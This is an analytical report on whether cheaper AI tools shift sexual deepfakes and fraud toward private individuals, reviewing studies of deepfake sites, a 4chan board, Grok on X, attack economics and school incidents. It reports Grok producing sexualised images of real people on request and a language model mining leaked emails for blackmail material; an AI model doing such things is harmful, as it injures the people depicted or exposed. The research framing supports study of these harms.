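The share of fakes that depict private individuals can rise even if interest in celebrities hasn't fallen. For example, a site might host 900 fakes of celebrities and 100 of private individuals, and a few years later host 1,800 of each. The share depicting private individuals would have risen from 10% to 50%, but the number of celebrity fakes would also have doubled.

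Under the condition, lower costs should lead to more fakes of public figures. If each viewer is worth one cent, a fake that costs $87.50 needs 8,750 viewers to cover its cost, while one that costs about six cents needs just over six. A regional weather presenter might never have attracted 8,750 viewers but could easily attract seven. Hawkins and colleagues found downloadable models of people ranging from celebrities to Instagram users without significant followings, as one would expect if makers were moving on to less famous people.

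The conclusion is only that the number of private individuals depicted grows faster than the number of celebrities, so celebrity fakes can grow too without contradicting it. But a study that reports only each group's share of fakes can't show whether abusers moved from celebrities to private individuals or new abusers joined the old ones. To tell which happened, researchers need the number of fakes in each group over time.

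### Why fraud is different

A person who commits fraud wants money, and a private individual's money is as good as a celebrity's. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the condition for financially motivated crime: the average gain from an attempt must exceed its cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and collecting the money. For a telephone scam, if p is the chance of success, t is the amount taken and c is the cost of a call, the criminal profits when

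p × t > c.

Suppose one call in 1,000 brings in $5,000. The average call is then worth $5, so the scam is profitable if a call costs less than that. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the audience or the victim's fame.

Obscurity therefore never protected ordinary people from theft. In the "Stuck in London" scam, which Herley discusses, a criminal took over someone's account and wrote to the owner's friends, claiming to be stranded abroad and in need of money. The owner and the friends were usually all private individuals, and the scam did not require a voice clone.

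Lower costs do change whom criminals can afford to impersonate with a convincing voice. A clone of a film star's voice might fool a million strangers, while a clone of somebody's grandson works only on people who know him. If a clone takes days of studio work, only the film star's is likely to be worth making, but if it is free, the grandson's may be worth making for a single call. The audience argument therefore applies to the person impersonated, but not to the person deceived.

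Lower costs also let criminals approach more people. If a clone doubled the chance of success in the example, the average call would be worth $10, and calls that cost $7 would become profitable. Criminals could also be less selective. Herley considers a scam that would work on one person in 10,000, where the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The criminal has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among people who would fall for the scam as among everyone else. If cheaper calls let him break even with one success in 200, a trait 50 times as common would be enough. Herley told Threatpost that when costs rise more slowly than rewards, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

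A voice-clone call differs somewhat from that kind of crime because the caller has to know something about each family. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name might give a criminal access to the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the information is worth. Similarly, a free clone of a young man's voice is useless to a criminal who doesn't know his grandmother's telephone number.

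This kind of research used to take a lot of effort, which protected people with modest savings. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that criminals who must spend effort on each victim have to choose victims worth more than average. If AI makes that research easy as well, personalised fraud could spread from rich people to people of ordinary means. Many of the rich victims were also private individuals, so a study that sorted victims by fame could miss the change.

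## Evidence on who appears in sexual deepfakes

Counts of the people depicted in sexual deepfakes leave little doubt that many are now private individuals, but it is far less certain that their share has risen, or by how much. Nearly everyone in the sexual deepfake videos that researchers found in 2019 was a celebrity, while most of the fakes on one message board in early 2026 showed people who were not. That difference would fit a shift toward private individuals as tools became cheaper, but the counts come from different places, which had different rules about whom users could depict.

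### Early counts

The best-known count is Deeptrace's 2019 survey of deepfake videos. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) repeats its main result, that 96% of deepfake content online was pornographic. Deeptrace separately reported that the people in the pornographic videos were all or nearly all famous women. Because the survey covered only videos, it left out the still pictures that undressing apps were already producing in 2019.

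A year later the company, by then renamed Sensity, extended its research to still pictures by studying a bot on the messaging app Telegram that made fake nudes from photographs of women. It found that users had publicly posted fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life. The respondents were not a random sample, and some may have been boasting, but the scale of the abuse also suggests that many of the targets were private individuals. There are far fewer female celebrities than the 680,000-plus women who, according to news reports cited in *Behind the Deepfake*, appear in fake nudes made with apps like Telegram.

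Two surveys by the same company, about a year apart, therefore produced nearly opposite results. This is probably because the technique behind the deepfakes in the 2019 survey needed hundreds of images and was worth the effort only for a large audience, while the bot needed one photograph and was worth using without an audience. Users' tastes are unlikely to have changed that fast.

Two teams have counted the people targeted on MrDeepFakes. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, collected posts from the site's forum from its opening in February 2018 to August 2021. They identified 455 people whose face images members had shared or discussed as material for face swaps. All 455 were public figures, and 77.7% came from entertainment, sport or social media. However, the names came from a section called "Celebrity Facesets", where private individuals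 were unlikely to appear.

In late 2023, Han and colleagues investigated the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the finished videos and found that 271 (14%) fell short of the site's own follower thresholds. Twenty-nine had no online presence. The true proportion of private individuals could be higher, because the researchers did not look up the less frequently depicted half, and over 40% of everyone depicted appeared in only one video. It could also be lower, because some people may have deleted their accounts after finding deepfakes of themselves, and the Guatemalan newscasters described earlier fell below the thresholds even though they were not private individuals in any ordinary sense.

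The apparent rise on the site, from none of 455 people to 14% of 1,942, may partly reflect differences in counting. One team counted shared face images and the other counted videos, and only Han and colleagues applied a follower threshold. A minor social media personality could therefore be a public figure in the earlier count and a non-celebrity in the later one. Buyers mostly asked for celebrities, or said they did. In eight of the 263 paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer said the person was not a celebrity, and in two of those the buyer described someone they knew.

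Civitai, a website where people share image models, also hosts many models of celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues examined the 100 most downloaded models tagged "Celebrity" and found that 46 depicted film and television performers, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography, 13 internet personalities and two groups. Because they searched for that tag, their sample can't show how celebrities compare in number with private individuals. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new models with the tag in December 2024 alone, so interest in faking celebrities had not faded.

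Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests that users posted on Civitai, with offers of payment, between October 2023 and January 2025. They confirmed that 323 of these asked for fakes of real people, disproportionately female celebrities. So a site where users request what they want can still concentrate on famous people. However, most of the requests were for tools that steer an image model, and a reusable tool is worth more to someone who wants many pictures of a film star than to someone who wants one picture of a neighbour.

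### The 4chan request board

The strongest evidence for a shift comes from a 4chan board where users ask for sexual images of anyone they like. A requester typically posts an ordinary photograph and says what he wants, and a provider may post the result. Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used software to find 15,902 sexual images that an AI model had generated or altered. They also checked 200 videos by hand and, because more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, counted all 8,203 videos, for a total of 24,105 items.

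Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items (53.5% of the images and 60.3% of the videos) and were the subject of 74.8% of the 16,876 requests. Providers answered 22.6% of all requests, including 25.2% of those for celebrities and 21.7% of those for non-celebrities, so the interest in non-celebrities came mainly from requesters. Users also posted fakes that nobody had requested, which may be why celebrities make up a larger share of the items than of the requests.

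The request figure probably overstates private individuals' share of total demand, since many people who want a celebrity fake can find an existing one.

The 55.8% may be too low in another respect, because it is a share of items rather than of people. Cui and colleagues identified 2,700 celebrities in about 10,700 items, or roughly four each. They describe the non-celebrities as far more numerous, each appearing in only a few items. If non-celebrities averaged two items each, they would make up about 71% of the people depicted.

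These findings depend on an AI model's judgement of who was famous, and the model mislabelled 12 of 100 test images. If it was equally likely to mislabel celebrities and non-celebrities, the true share of non-celebrity items would be about 58%. If every error was a celebrity it failed to recognise, the share would be about 44%, no longer a majority.

There is some reason to suspect errors of that kind. The researchers added a second pass to stop the model from misclassifying ordinary people as celebrities, and any face the model could not identify counted as a non-celebrity. The instructions also described messy backgrounds and uneven lighting as signs of an ordinary person, so the model might classify a celebrity in a holiday snapshot as a non-celebrity. A woman invented by an image model would also count as a non-celebrity, because the method does not check that the person exists. Such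 images are probably rare on a board where people post photographs of women they want to see undressed.

Even a correct "non-celebrity" label doesn't prove that the requester knew the person. Cui and colleagues conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles, but under their rule a stranger with 3,000 Instagram followers also counts as a non-celebrity. One provider accepted only people from "real life" and excluded celebrities and Instagram accounts, which suggests that some users were requesting deepfakes of strangers from Instagram. Another provider asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Some requesters presumably could answer, but Cui and colleagues did not count them.

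A few providers had a large influence on who appeared. About 91% of posts were anonymous, but 61 users who posted under a name and contributed at least five fakes each were responsible for 20.7% of all items. The most prolific posted 780. The top ten accounted for about 13.5% of everything on the board, and six of them had opened threads with their own rules about requests. If these users changed their rules, the board's share of non-celebrities could move by several points without any change in the tools or in what users wanted. Such effects might not average out over the 41 days studied.

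One comparison within the board supports the cost explanation. SDXL, a downloadable image model, produced 36.4% of the fully synthetic celebrity images but only 18.2% of the non-celebrity ones. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to add-on models that people had already trained on particular celebrities. Of the sexual add-ons for specific people that users shared on the board, 98.6% depicted famous women. Image-to-video models need no such add-on, and non-celebrities appear more often in the videos than in the images. But the gap is only seven percentage points, and the classifier may be worse at recognising faces in videos.

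### Where the 4.7% comes from

In their abstract, Cui and colleagues compare their figure of 55.8% with "only 4.7% in prior studies". That would be a twelvefold increase, but they do not say which studies they mean.

The 4.7% figure most likely comes from the MrDeepFakes study by Han and colleagues. Their detailed results show that 95.3% of the people they investigated were women, whatever their occupation, although their introduction describes this 95.3% as "women actors and musicians". If this study is the source, the remaining 4.7% were people who were not women, some of whom may be very famous men. Hawkins and colleagues also report 4.7%, but as the share of models in one model family that had names advertising sexual content. Neither figure measures how many private individuals were depicted.

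The best available figure from MrDeepFakes is 14%, the share of people who fell below the site's thresholds. Using 14% instead of 4.7% reduces the apparent increase from twelvefold to fourfold, but this still compares a share of people with a share of items.

The comparison is also between a site that banned deepfakes of private individuals, MrDeepFakes, and a 4chan board that allowed them. MrDeepFakes enforced its rule poorly, but a moderator told one buyer that the site moderated uploads of non-celebrities, and people who wanted fakes of an acquaintance had an obvious reason to go elsewhere. Some providers on 4chan refused to make fakes of celebrities. Part of the gap between 14% and 55.8% must come from these rules, but how much cannot be determined from the two numbers alone.

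### Grok on X

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok on X, which has a much broader public. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people that a user had requested. A human annotator reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

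The definition covered more than fake nudes. About 60% of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothing, and 42% included a request to remove clothes or show more of the body. Most conversations were about one person, and 80.9% of the people depicted looked feminine.

Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people depicted, slightly less than celebrities at 23.9% and content creators at 25.1%. Politicians and adult content creators together accounted for about 11%, and the remaining 16.7% were "other". These categories are unreliable. In a sample of 200 checked for accuracy, the AI model had assigned the right public role only 52% of the time, mostly confusing private individuals, content creators and "other". Two human annotators also disagreed fairly often before agreeing on the correct answers.

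Fontana and colleagues call their figure for private individuals conservative because some people in the other categories may also be private, but some content creators could also have been mislabelled as private. The share would be 39% if everyone labelled "other" were private, and about 65% if all the content creators were too. Many content creators have small followings, so Cui and colleagues' rule would class some of them as non-celebrities. The difference between 22.7% on X and 55.8% on 4chan may therefore be due as much to how the studies categorised people as to differences between the sites' users.

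The setting also affects who appears in these images. Someone who wants a fake of a colleague may not want to ask Grok for it on X, where she and everyone else can see the request. But private individuals also post many photographs of themselves on X, and Grok can alter them. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

As on 4chan, a minority of users did much of the harm. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for an image. The 170 who made more than one such request accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Banning the repeat requesters would still have left the other 669 people, who made one request each.

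The data cover only five weeks, all after X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026. They show that private individuals were among those depicted but include no earlier period for comparison.

### Why counts may miss private individuals

Cui and colleagues give three reasons why earlier research may have overlooked private individuals. First, ten celebrities account for 15.7% of the celebrity items on the board and fifty account for 38.4%, while private individuals each appear in only a few items, so no single case stands out. Second, fakes of private individuals tend to stay where someone first posted them, so researchers who sample popular websites won't see them. Third, celebrities attract press coverage and have more help in responding, while private individuals may keep quiet to protect their privacy.

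Press coverage affects what the public believes more than it affects a count made by downloading a website, but the other two reasons can distort such a count. Han and colleagues looked up only the people who appeared most often, which left out those most likely to be obscure. And every study of public posts misses fakes that remain on someone's phone or in a group chat. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe what people made with nudify apps or shared in private communities.

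Undercounting makes it more likely that private individuals are a large share of the people depicted today, but it weakens the evidence that their share has grown. If researchers overlooked private individuals in 2019 and 2023, the early figures were too low, and some of the apparent rise happened only because Cui and colleagues looked where private individuals were easier to find. In 2020, users of the Telegram bot were already requesting images of women they knew, which suggests that the early figures did miss private individuals.

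### What would show a shift

The counts differ in so many ways that their dates are not a good guide to what changed.

| Source | Venue and period | What the researchers counted | Private or non-celebrity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptrace | Online videos, 2019 | People in pornographic deepfakes | None or almost none |
| Sensity | Telegram bot, 2020 | Users' stated interest | 63% |
| Timmerman and colleagues | MrDeepFakes forum, 2018–2021 | 455 people with shared face images | None |
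| Han and colleagues | MrDeepFakes videos, 2023 | 1,942 most depicted people | 14% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4chan board, early 2026 | 24,105 images and videos | 55.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4chan board, early 2026 | 16,876 requests | 74.8% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Grok on X, early 2026 | People in confirmed cases | 22.7% |

Venue explains the pattern at least as well as date does. The two highest shares of private individuals, recorded about five years apart, come from places where anyone could submit a photograph of anyone. The lowest come from video sites and forums for celebrity fans. This is compatible with the cost argument, since the Telegram bot also needed only one photograph. But it suggests that the important change came when one-photograph tools first appeared, around 2019 or 2020, rather than with the better models of recent years.

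A clean test would follow one venue over several years in which its rules about whom users may depict didn't change. The researchers would need to use one definition of a private individual throughout, and have people check a random sample from each year, because an AI model's ability to recognise celebrities may change. They would also need to report the numbers of people and items as well as the shares, and should record how requesters said they knew the person, where they did.

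Researchers can no longer use MrDeepFakes to track who appears in sexual deepfakes over time, because it closed in May 2025. They might be able to use the 4chan board if enough of its old threads survive, although users who left MrDeepFakes may have brought their interest in celebrities to the board. Researchers could sample the same six weeks of each year from 2018 onward and include hand-edited fakes.

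Requests for sexual deepfakes would be worth tracking separately from the deepfakes produced. If most requests already concerned private individuals in 2018 and providers ignored them, then cheaper tools changed which requests were fulfilled. If requests for private individuals rose only after the tools improved, the tools probably helped create the demand.

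## Number of attackers and skill of attackers

Knowing who appears in sexual deepfakes does not tell a forecaster how much more harm a cheaper tool will cause. A hundred times as many people might attempt an abuse and add very little harm, if most of the newcomers are bad at it. For abuse that consists of many separate incidents, the total harm in a year is

H = N × a × p × h,

where N is the number of attackers, a is the average number of attempts each of them makes, p is the share of attempts that succeed, and h is the average harm per success. In fraud, h can be a sum of money. Nobody has an agreed unit for the harm of a sexual deepfake, but the formula still helps to separate the causes of an increase.

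Cheap tools mainly raise N and a, because more people can become attackers and each can make more fakes in the same time. Attacker skill, meaning the abilities an attacker needs beyond operating the tool, mainly affects p and h, because a good liar persuades more people and gets more money out of each.

Suppose ten practised fraudsters each make 1,000 calls a year, succeed on 1% of them and take $5,000 each time. Together they steal $500,000 a year. A cheap tool then attracts 990 beginners, who each make ten calls a year, succeed on 0.1% of them and take $1,000 each time. The beginners steal about $10,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of attackers raises the total stolen by 2%. If the beginners were as active and skilled as the first ten, the total would be $50 million.

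This division of the four factors is only approximate, because a better tool can also raise the success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the same four factors to nine kinds of computer attack. Using the procedure explained in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the researchers estimated the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, asked experts how much AI at a given level of ability would change each factor, and combined the answers by simulation. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. These results rest on experts' judgements about hacking rather than counts of real attacks, but they are a good reason not to assume that AI changes only the number of attempts.

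### The limiting step

The limiting step of an abuse is the one that currently caps how often it succeeds. If untrained people started using the same tool and harm rose in proportion to their number, then the tool already does everything difficult, and the number of attackers determines the harm. If harm rose by less than that, the newcomers lack something the tool doesn't supply, and attacker skill is part of the limiting step.

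Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, worked out how the number of steps in an attack affects who is likely to succeed. They studied the deliberate release of a disease, but the arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. They assumed that powerful attackers are more likely to complete each step and that there are far more weak attackers. If an attacker has a chance q of completing each of k independent steps, the chance of completing them all is qᵏ.

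For example, one strong attacker might complete each step of a task 95% of the time, while 1,000 weak attackers each complete a step half the time. If everyone tries a 20-step task once, the expected number of successes is 0.36 for the strong attacker and 0.001 for all the weak attackers combined. For a ten-step task, the figures are 0.60 and 0.98, so the weak attackers together have more expected successes than the strong one, even though nobody's skill has changed.

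Removing steps helps the least skilled attackers most. Suppose a weak attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step and a strong attacker has a 95% chance. When a chatbot on a social network merged the four steps of making and spreading a sexual deepfake into one, the weak attacker's chance of success would have risen from 6% to 50%, and the strong attacker's from 81% to 95%.

The steps in a real attack are rarely equally hard, and when they differ, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest ones matter most. Suppose three steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fourth succeeds 1% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.73%. Removing the three easy steps raises it only to 1%, while making the hard step ten times as likely to succeed raises it to 7.3%. Perfecting a step that already works 90% of the time can increase successes by at most a ninth. If most fraudulent calls fail for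 reasons other than how the voice sounds, a company could spend years making its synthetic voices more lifelike and hardly change the amount of fraud.

Language models that write code have come close to putting the test into practice, because they gave a powerful tool to people who couldn't program. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that used AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025, and studied about 3,200 of them closely. Beginners reported little success with the tools, while people who could already program found them useful for saving time.

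The researchers argue that programming had not been holding most of these criminals back, because ready-made scripts were already circulating and a criminal business depended more on administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out than on code. When they extended the data to July 2026, they found that many more forum users had taken up AI coding tools, but beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Others finished a program but couldn't make money from it.

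This evidence is fairly good for open forums but much weaker for professional criminals, who may talk in private or say nothing about a method that works. Coding tools have also improved quickly, so a beginner who failed in 2025 might succeed now.

Even when the newcomers are competent, harm can fail to rise in proportion to their number because they compete for something scarce. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Thieves often need a "mule", a person who receives the stolen money and passes it on. If mules are in short supply, stealing more passwords mostly makes each password worth less. An observer might then think harm had leveled off because the newcomers lacked skill, when the cause was the shortage of mules.

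### Summed harm and the most capable attacker

Adding up incidents makes sense when each victim suffers separately, but other harms depend on whether anyone at all can do a particular thing. For example, a forged recording of a president that no expert can expose might cause a crisis on its own. Whether such a recording appears depends on the skill of the most capable forger, and more people who lack that skill don't make it more likely.

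These two sorts of harm respond very differently to a larger pool of attackers. Suppose attackers' skill follows a normal distribution and their number rises from 100 to 10,000, with no change in the average or spread of skill. Summed harm rises a hundredfold, but the best attacker's skill rises, on average, only from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Similarly, suppose men's heights average 178 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7. A group of 10,000 men weighs a hundred times as much as a group of 100, but its tallest member will be about 205 centimetres tall, compared with about 196 in the smaller group.

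If the newcomers are all less able than the best of the original 100, the best attacker is no more skilled than before. This is plausible when a tool becomes easier to use, since people who could manage the difficult version had less reason to wait for the easier one. But the newcomers might be better at something else. A brilliant con artist who never learned to use face-swapping software could become the most capable attacker once it required no learning.

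A gain of 1.4 standard deviations can also matter if it takes someone past a threshold. The table shows the chance that at least one attacker is skilled enough, assuming every attacker's skill is drawn from the same normal distribution.

| Skill required, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance with 100 attackers | Chance with 10,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 13% | Almost 100% |
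| 4 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Having more attackers makes a large difference to a task that was just out of the smaller group's reach, but little to one that somebody in that group could probably do already.

The bell curve may underestimate the ability of the best attackers. Sandberg and Nelson assume that attackers' power follows a power law, in which extreme values are much more common. If people with ten times the ability are a hundredth as common, the best of 10,000 will typically be about ten times as able as the best of 100. Nobody has measured how ability is distributed among people who make fakes.

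Luck also affects the result. If every attempt has the same small chance q of success, whoever makes it, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. If q is one in a million, 100 attempts give a 0.01% chance and 10,000 give a 1% chance. So if success is mostly luck, the chance of harm grows almost in proportion to the number of attackers, even when a single success does all the harm.

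A fall in cost usually improves the best attacker's technology too, which this section has so far treated as fixed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper AI training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who still spends $1,000 gets a better model than before. Both effects follow from the same improvement, so rich developers can stay ahead while everyone else reaches the level those developers had earlier.

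The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvement has no practical use. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. A fake that only needs to be recognisable reaches its ceiling early, and after that cheaper technology mainly adds attackers. But if a fake has to get past a detector, it might never reach a ceiling, because the detector can improve too. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can be very valuable in direct competition.

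Pilz and colleagues model the cost of training, but most people who make sexual deepfakes use a model that somebody else trained. They acknowledge that this lets people with little money skip the investment. For this kind of abuse, the access effect can therefore occur all at once, when someone launches an app.

### The cost of effort per victim

Skill limits harm partly because a skilled person has only so many hours. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* turns this into a distinction between two kinds of attack. If C(m) is the cost of attacking m people, an attack is scalable when

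C(2m) < 2C(m),

so that reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much. Spam is the standard example. As Threatpost explains, someone who has set up the equipment to send five million emails can send ten million for almost nothing extra. When the attacker has to do some work for each person, C(2m) = 2C(m), and the attack is non-scalable.

Mass spam reaches far more people than individually targeted messages for the same money. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, so each email cost 0.0008 cents if the campaign broke even. If a criminal instead spent an hour on each person, with that hour valued at the American minimum wage, $2,800 would cover 386 people.

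Personalised attacks succeed more often. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic fraudulent email and 72% fell for a personalised one. But a spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people as an attacker who targets them individually. Personalising the emails would be profitable for the spammer only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each, which is too little to pay for any human effort.

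This gap is why targeted criminals need richer victims. If a rival reaches 10,000 times as many people, a criminal who takes 1,000 times as much from each victim must also succeed ten times as often to earn as much. Targeting therefore requires wealth to be concentrated and visible to outsiders. Wealth is concentrated. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* estimates that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. Few people therefore have enough wealth to justify an hour of a criminal's time.

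An attack that works in a demonstration may therefore never become common. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* contrasts two ways of thinking about defence. A person targeted by a determined enemy is only as safe as their weakest defence, because the enemy will try everything. A criminal who attacks a whole population is held back by everyone's combined efforts, because the attack has to be profitable on average. Suppose a fraudulent call costs $3 to make and brings in $5 on average. If half of all families start hanging up and ringing the relative back, the average falls to $2.50 and the calls are no longer profitable. The other half are then safer too, unless criminals can tell the two groups apart.

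### Skill for hire and skill in software

The main objection to this is that attackers do not need to be skilled themselves. They can hire an expert, follow a script an expert wrote, or pay for software that does the difficult part. A harm that once depended on a few capable people can then grow with the number of their customers.

Cybercrime has already been through this change. Hughes and colleagues describe how a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools in the 1980s. In the 1990s, beginners began using tools they barely understood. Sellers later found it more profitable to sell the finished service because customers needed so much help with the tools, and buyers could then commit many crimes with almost no technical ability.

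Hiring an expert affects who can commit an abuse more than how much abuse is possible, because the expert's hours are limited. This is one reason a few busy providers can matter so much, as they did on the 4chan board. A script isn't limited by an expert's hours, since any number of people can copy it, but it may stop working when defenders change something. An automated service requires the least of its users and usually has one operator, whom the police or a payment company can pursue.

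*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that criminals have had to choose between putting a great deal of effort into one valuable victim and using the same simple attack on millions. In its formula, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Tailoring the attack to each victim would raise the profit per victim, but paying people to do it would cost too much. A language model that can read someone's messages and work out what matters to them might make it affordable.

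They tested the idea on a public archive of half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Without human help, a language model found information that a criminal could use for blackmail, including an executive's affair. In a related test, searching the whole archive for passwords and other secrets cost $60 to $100, or less than 70 cents an employee. That is less than a tenth of the hourly minimum wage in Herley's example, but at least 50,000 times what the spammer paid for each email.

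At that price, a criminal would still have to be selective, but less so. The cost was also falling quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that a newer model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. The criminal could also tolerate some mistakes by the model. If one attempt in ten fails because the model has invented something, income falls by about a tenth. However, the experiment started with emails that had already been obtained. In practice, someone would first have to break into the victim's computer, which could remain the limiting step.

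Software may even outperform people at persuasion. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams, in which a criminal builds an online relationship before asking for money. It drew on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, where trafficked or coerced workers each keep up dozens of conversations at once, and found that most of the labour went into gaining the victim's trust. An experiment then compared a language model with human operators at this task. Participants trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, against 18% for the humans. Complying with a request in a study is much less serious than handing over one's savings, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could collect the money. But it suggests that winning someone's trust does not always require a skilled person.

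Some of the forum users that Hughes and colleagues studied thought automated romance scams were easy to spot. Others thought the volume of machine-written messages was making victims warier and conversation with a real person more valuable. If they are right, wide use of a tool can lower p even as it raises a, and make human skill scarce again.

### Evidence that skill has stopped mattering

A rise in attempts would not show that software had replaced skill, because N and a can grow while nearly all newcomers fail. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the success rates of beginners and experienced attackers. If software has taken over the difficult part, these rates should converge soon after it becomes available. Researchers can rarely identify beginners among real criminals, so they usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

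Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming these crimes, people would be selling tools, guides and support for committing them with AI. They found no such market for AI agents that run the logistics of cybercrime, which suggests that software had not yet taken over those tasks. A falling price for expert work suggests that the skill has become less scarce, but it could also mean that fewer people want the work, so researchers also need the number of sales. Hughes and colleagues propose using the price of fake nudes to measure whether the restrictions that AI companies build into their models are working, because people who know how to get round them can charge more if the restrictions make such images hard to produce.

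Another sign would be a rise in the number of victims and a fall in the average loss, which should happen if tailored fraud spread to people with less money. The busiest few attackers should also account for a smaller share of successful attacks. Measuring that share requires separating customers from suppliers, because one operator could sell the same service to 10,000 people, and police records that named only the operator would make the customers' attacks look like the work of a single expert.

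## Sexual deepfakes in schools

Making a fake nude of a classmate takes far less skill than committing fraud or extortion, so this abuse is the most likely to grow simply because more people are able to commit it.

In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nudes from clothed photographs of more than 20 girls, aged between 11 and 17, and had shared them on WhatsApp. A youth court later gave 15 of the children involved a year's probation and made them take classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

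In August 2025, fake nudes spread among pupils at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Investigators found images of eight girls and two adults, and the sheriff's office charged two boys. The school district expelled one of the girls, aged 13, for attacking a boy on the school bus whom she accused of sharing the images.

In July 2026, police in South Korea's Gyeonggi province announced they had caught eight boys who made and shared sexual deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school. The boys had used everyday photographs of the girls, according to Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Police referred the four boys aged 14 or older to prosecutors and the four younger boys to a juvenile court.

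### Hundreds in the news, over a million in surveys

In April 2026 the online publication Indicator and the magazine WIRED published a map of 88 known school incidents in 28 countries, with more than 640 children depicted. That is about seven children per incident, but the true average must be higher because many of the news stories behind the map don't give a number.

Surveys suggest a far larger problem. UNICEF (2026), working with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that fight the sexual exploitation of children, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The notes to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* describe household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In the worst-affected countries, 1 child in 25 reported such a deepfake, or about 40 children in a sample of that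 size. The 1.2 million estimate is therefore based on reports from at most about 440 children, and chance alone could move a country's 40 up or down by a dozen.

The American child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. One in 17 said they had been the target of a sexual deepfake, and one in eight said they personally knew someone who had (Banerji, 2025, *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets*). Thorn's head of research said the first figure meant at least one young person in every classroom.

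Those two answers are hard to reconcile. If 1 in 17 young people had been targets and they were scattered at random, a student with 24 classmates would have a 77% chance of having at least one target among them, yet only about 12% of respondents knew of anyone. Cases cluster in particular schools, which lowers the 77%, and many targets presumably tell nobody. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question.

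In the summer of 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,316 students in the last four years of school. Its *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) reports that in the previous school year, 40% had heard of someone sharing a deepfake of a person connected with their school. These deepfakes include harmless jokes and faked racist remarks. Only 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake. Among the 1,006 teachers in the survey, the figures were 29% and 11%.

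Neither of CDT's percentages is the share of students depicted, since all the pupils in a school of 1,000 could truthfully say they had heard of the same single fake.

UNICEF's estimate is almost 1,900 times the number of children on the map. Much of the difference comes from what each includes. A case gets onto the map only if it involves a school and a journalist writes about it. It adds to the 640 children only if the journalist found out how many it affected. UNICEF's survey also covers fakes by strangers and adults, including fakes that schools never learned about.

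Official reports from South Korea suggest how many cases the press misses. 백 and 박 (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study of how Gyeonggi province responded to sexual deepfakes, cite a count by the country's education ministry. Between January and 6 September 2024, schools reported 617 people depicted, 588 of them pupils. That is nearly as many as the map shows for the whole world. But South Korea has about five million pupils, so the ministry's count includes fewer than 1 in 8,000 of them, which is far below 1 in 25.

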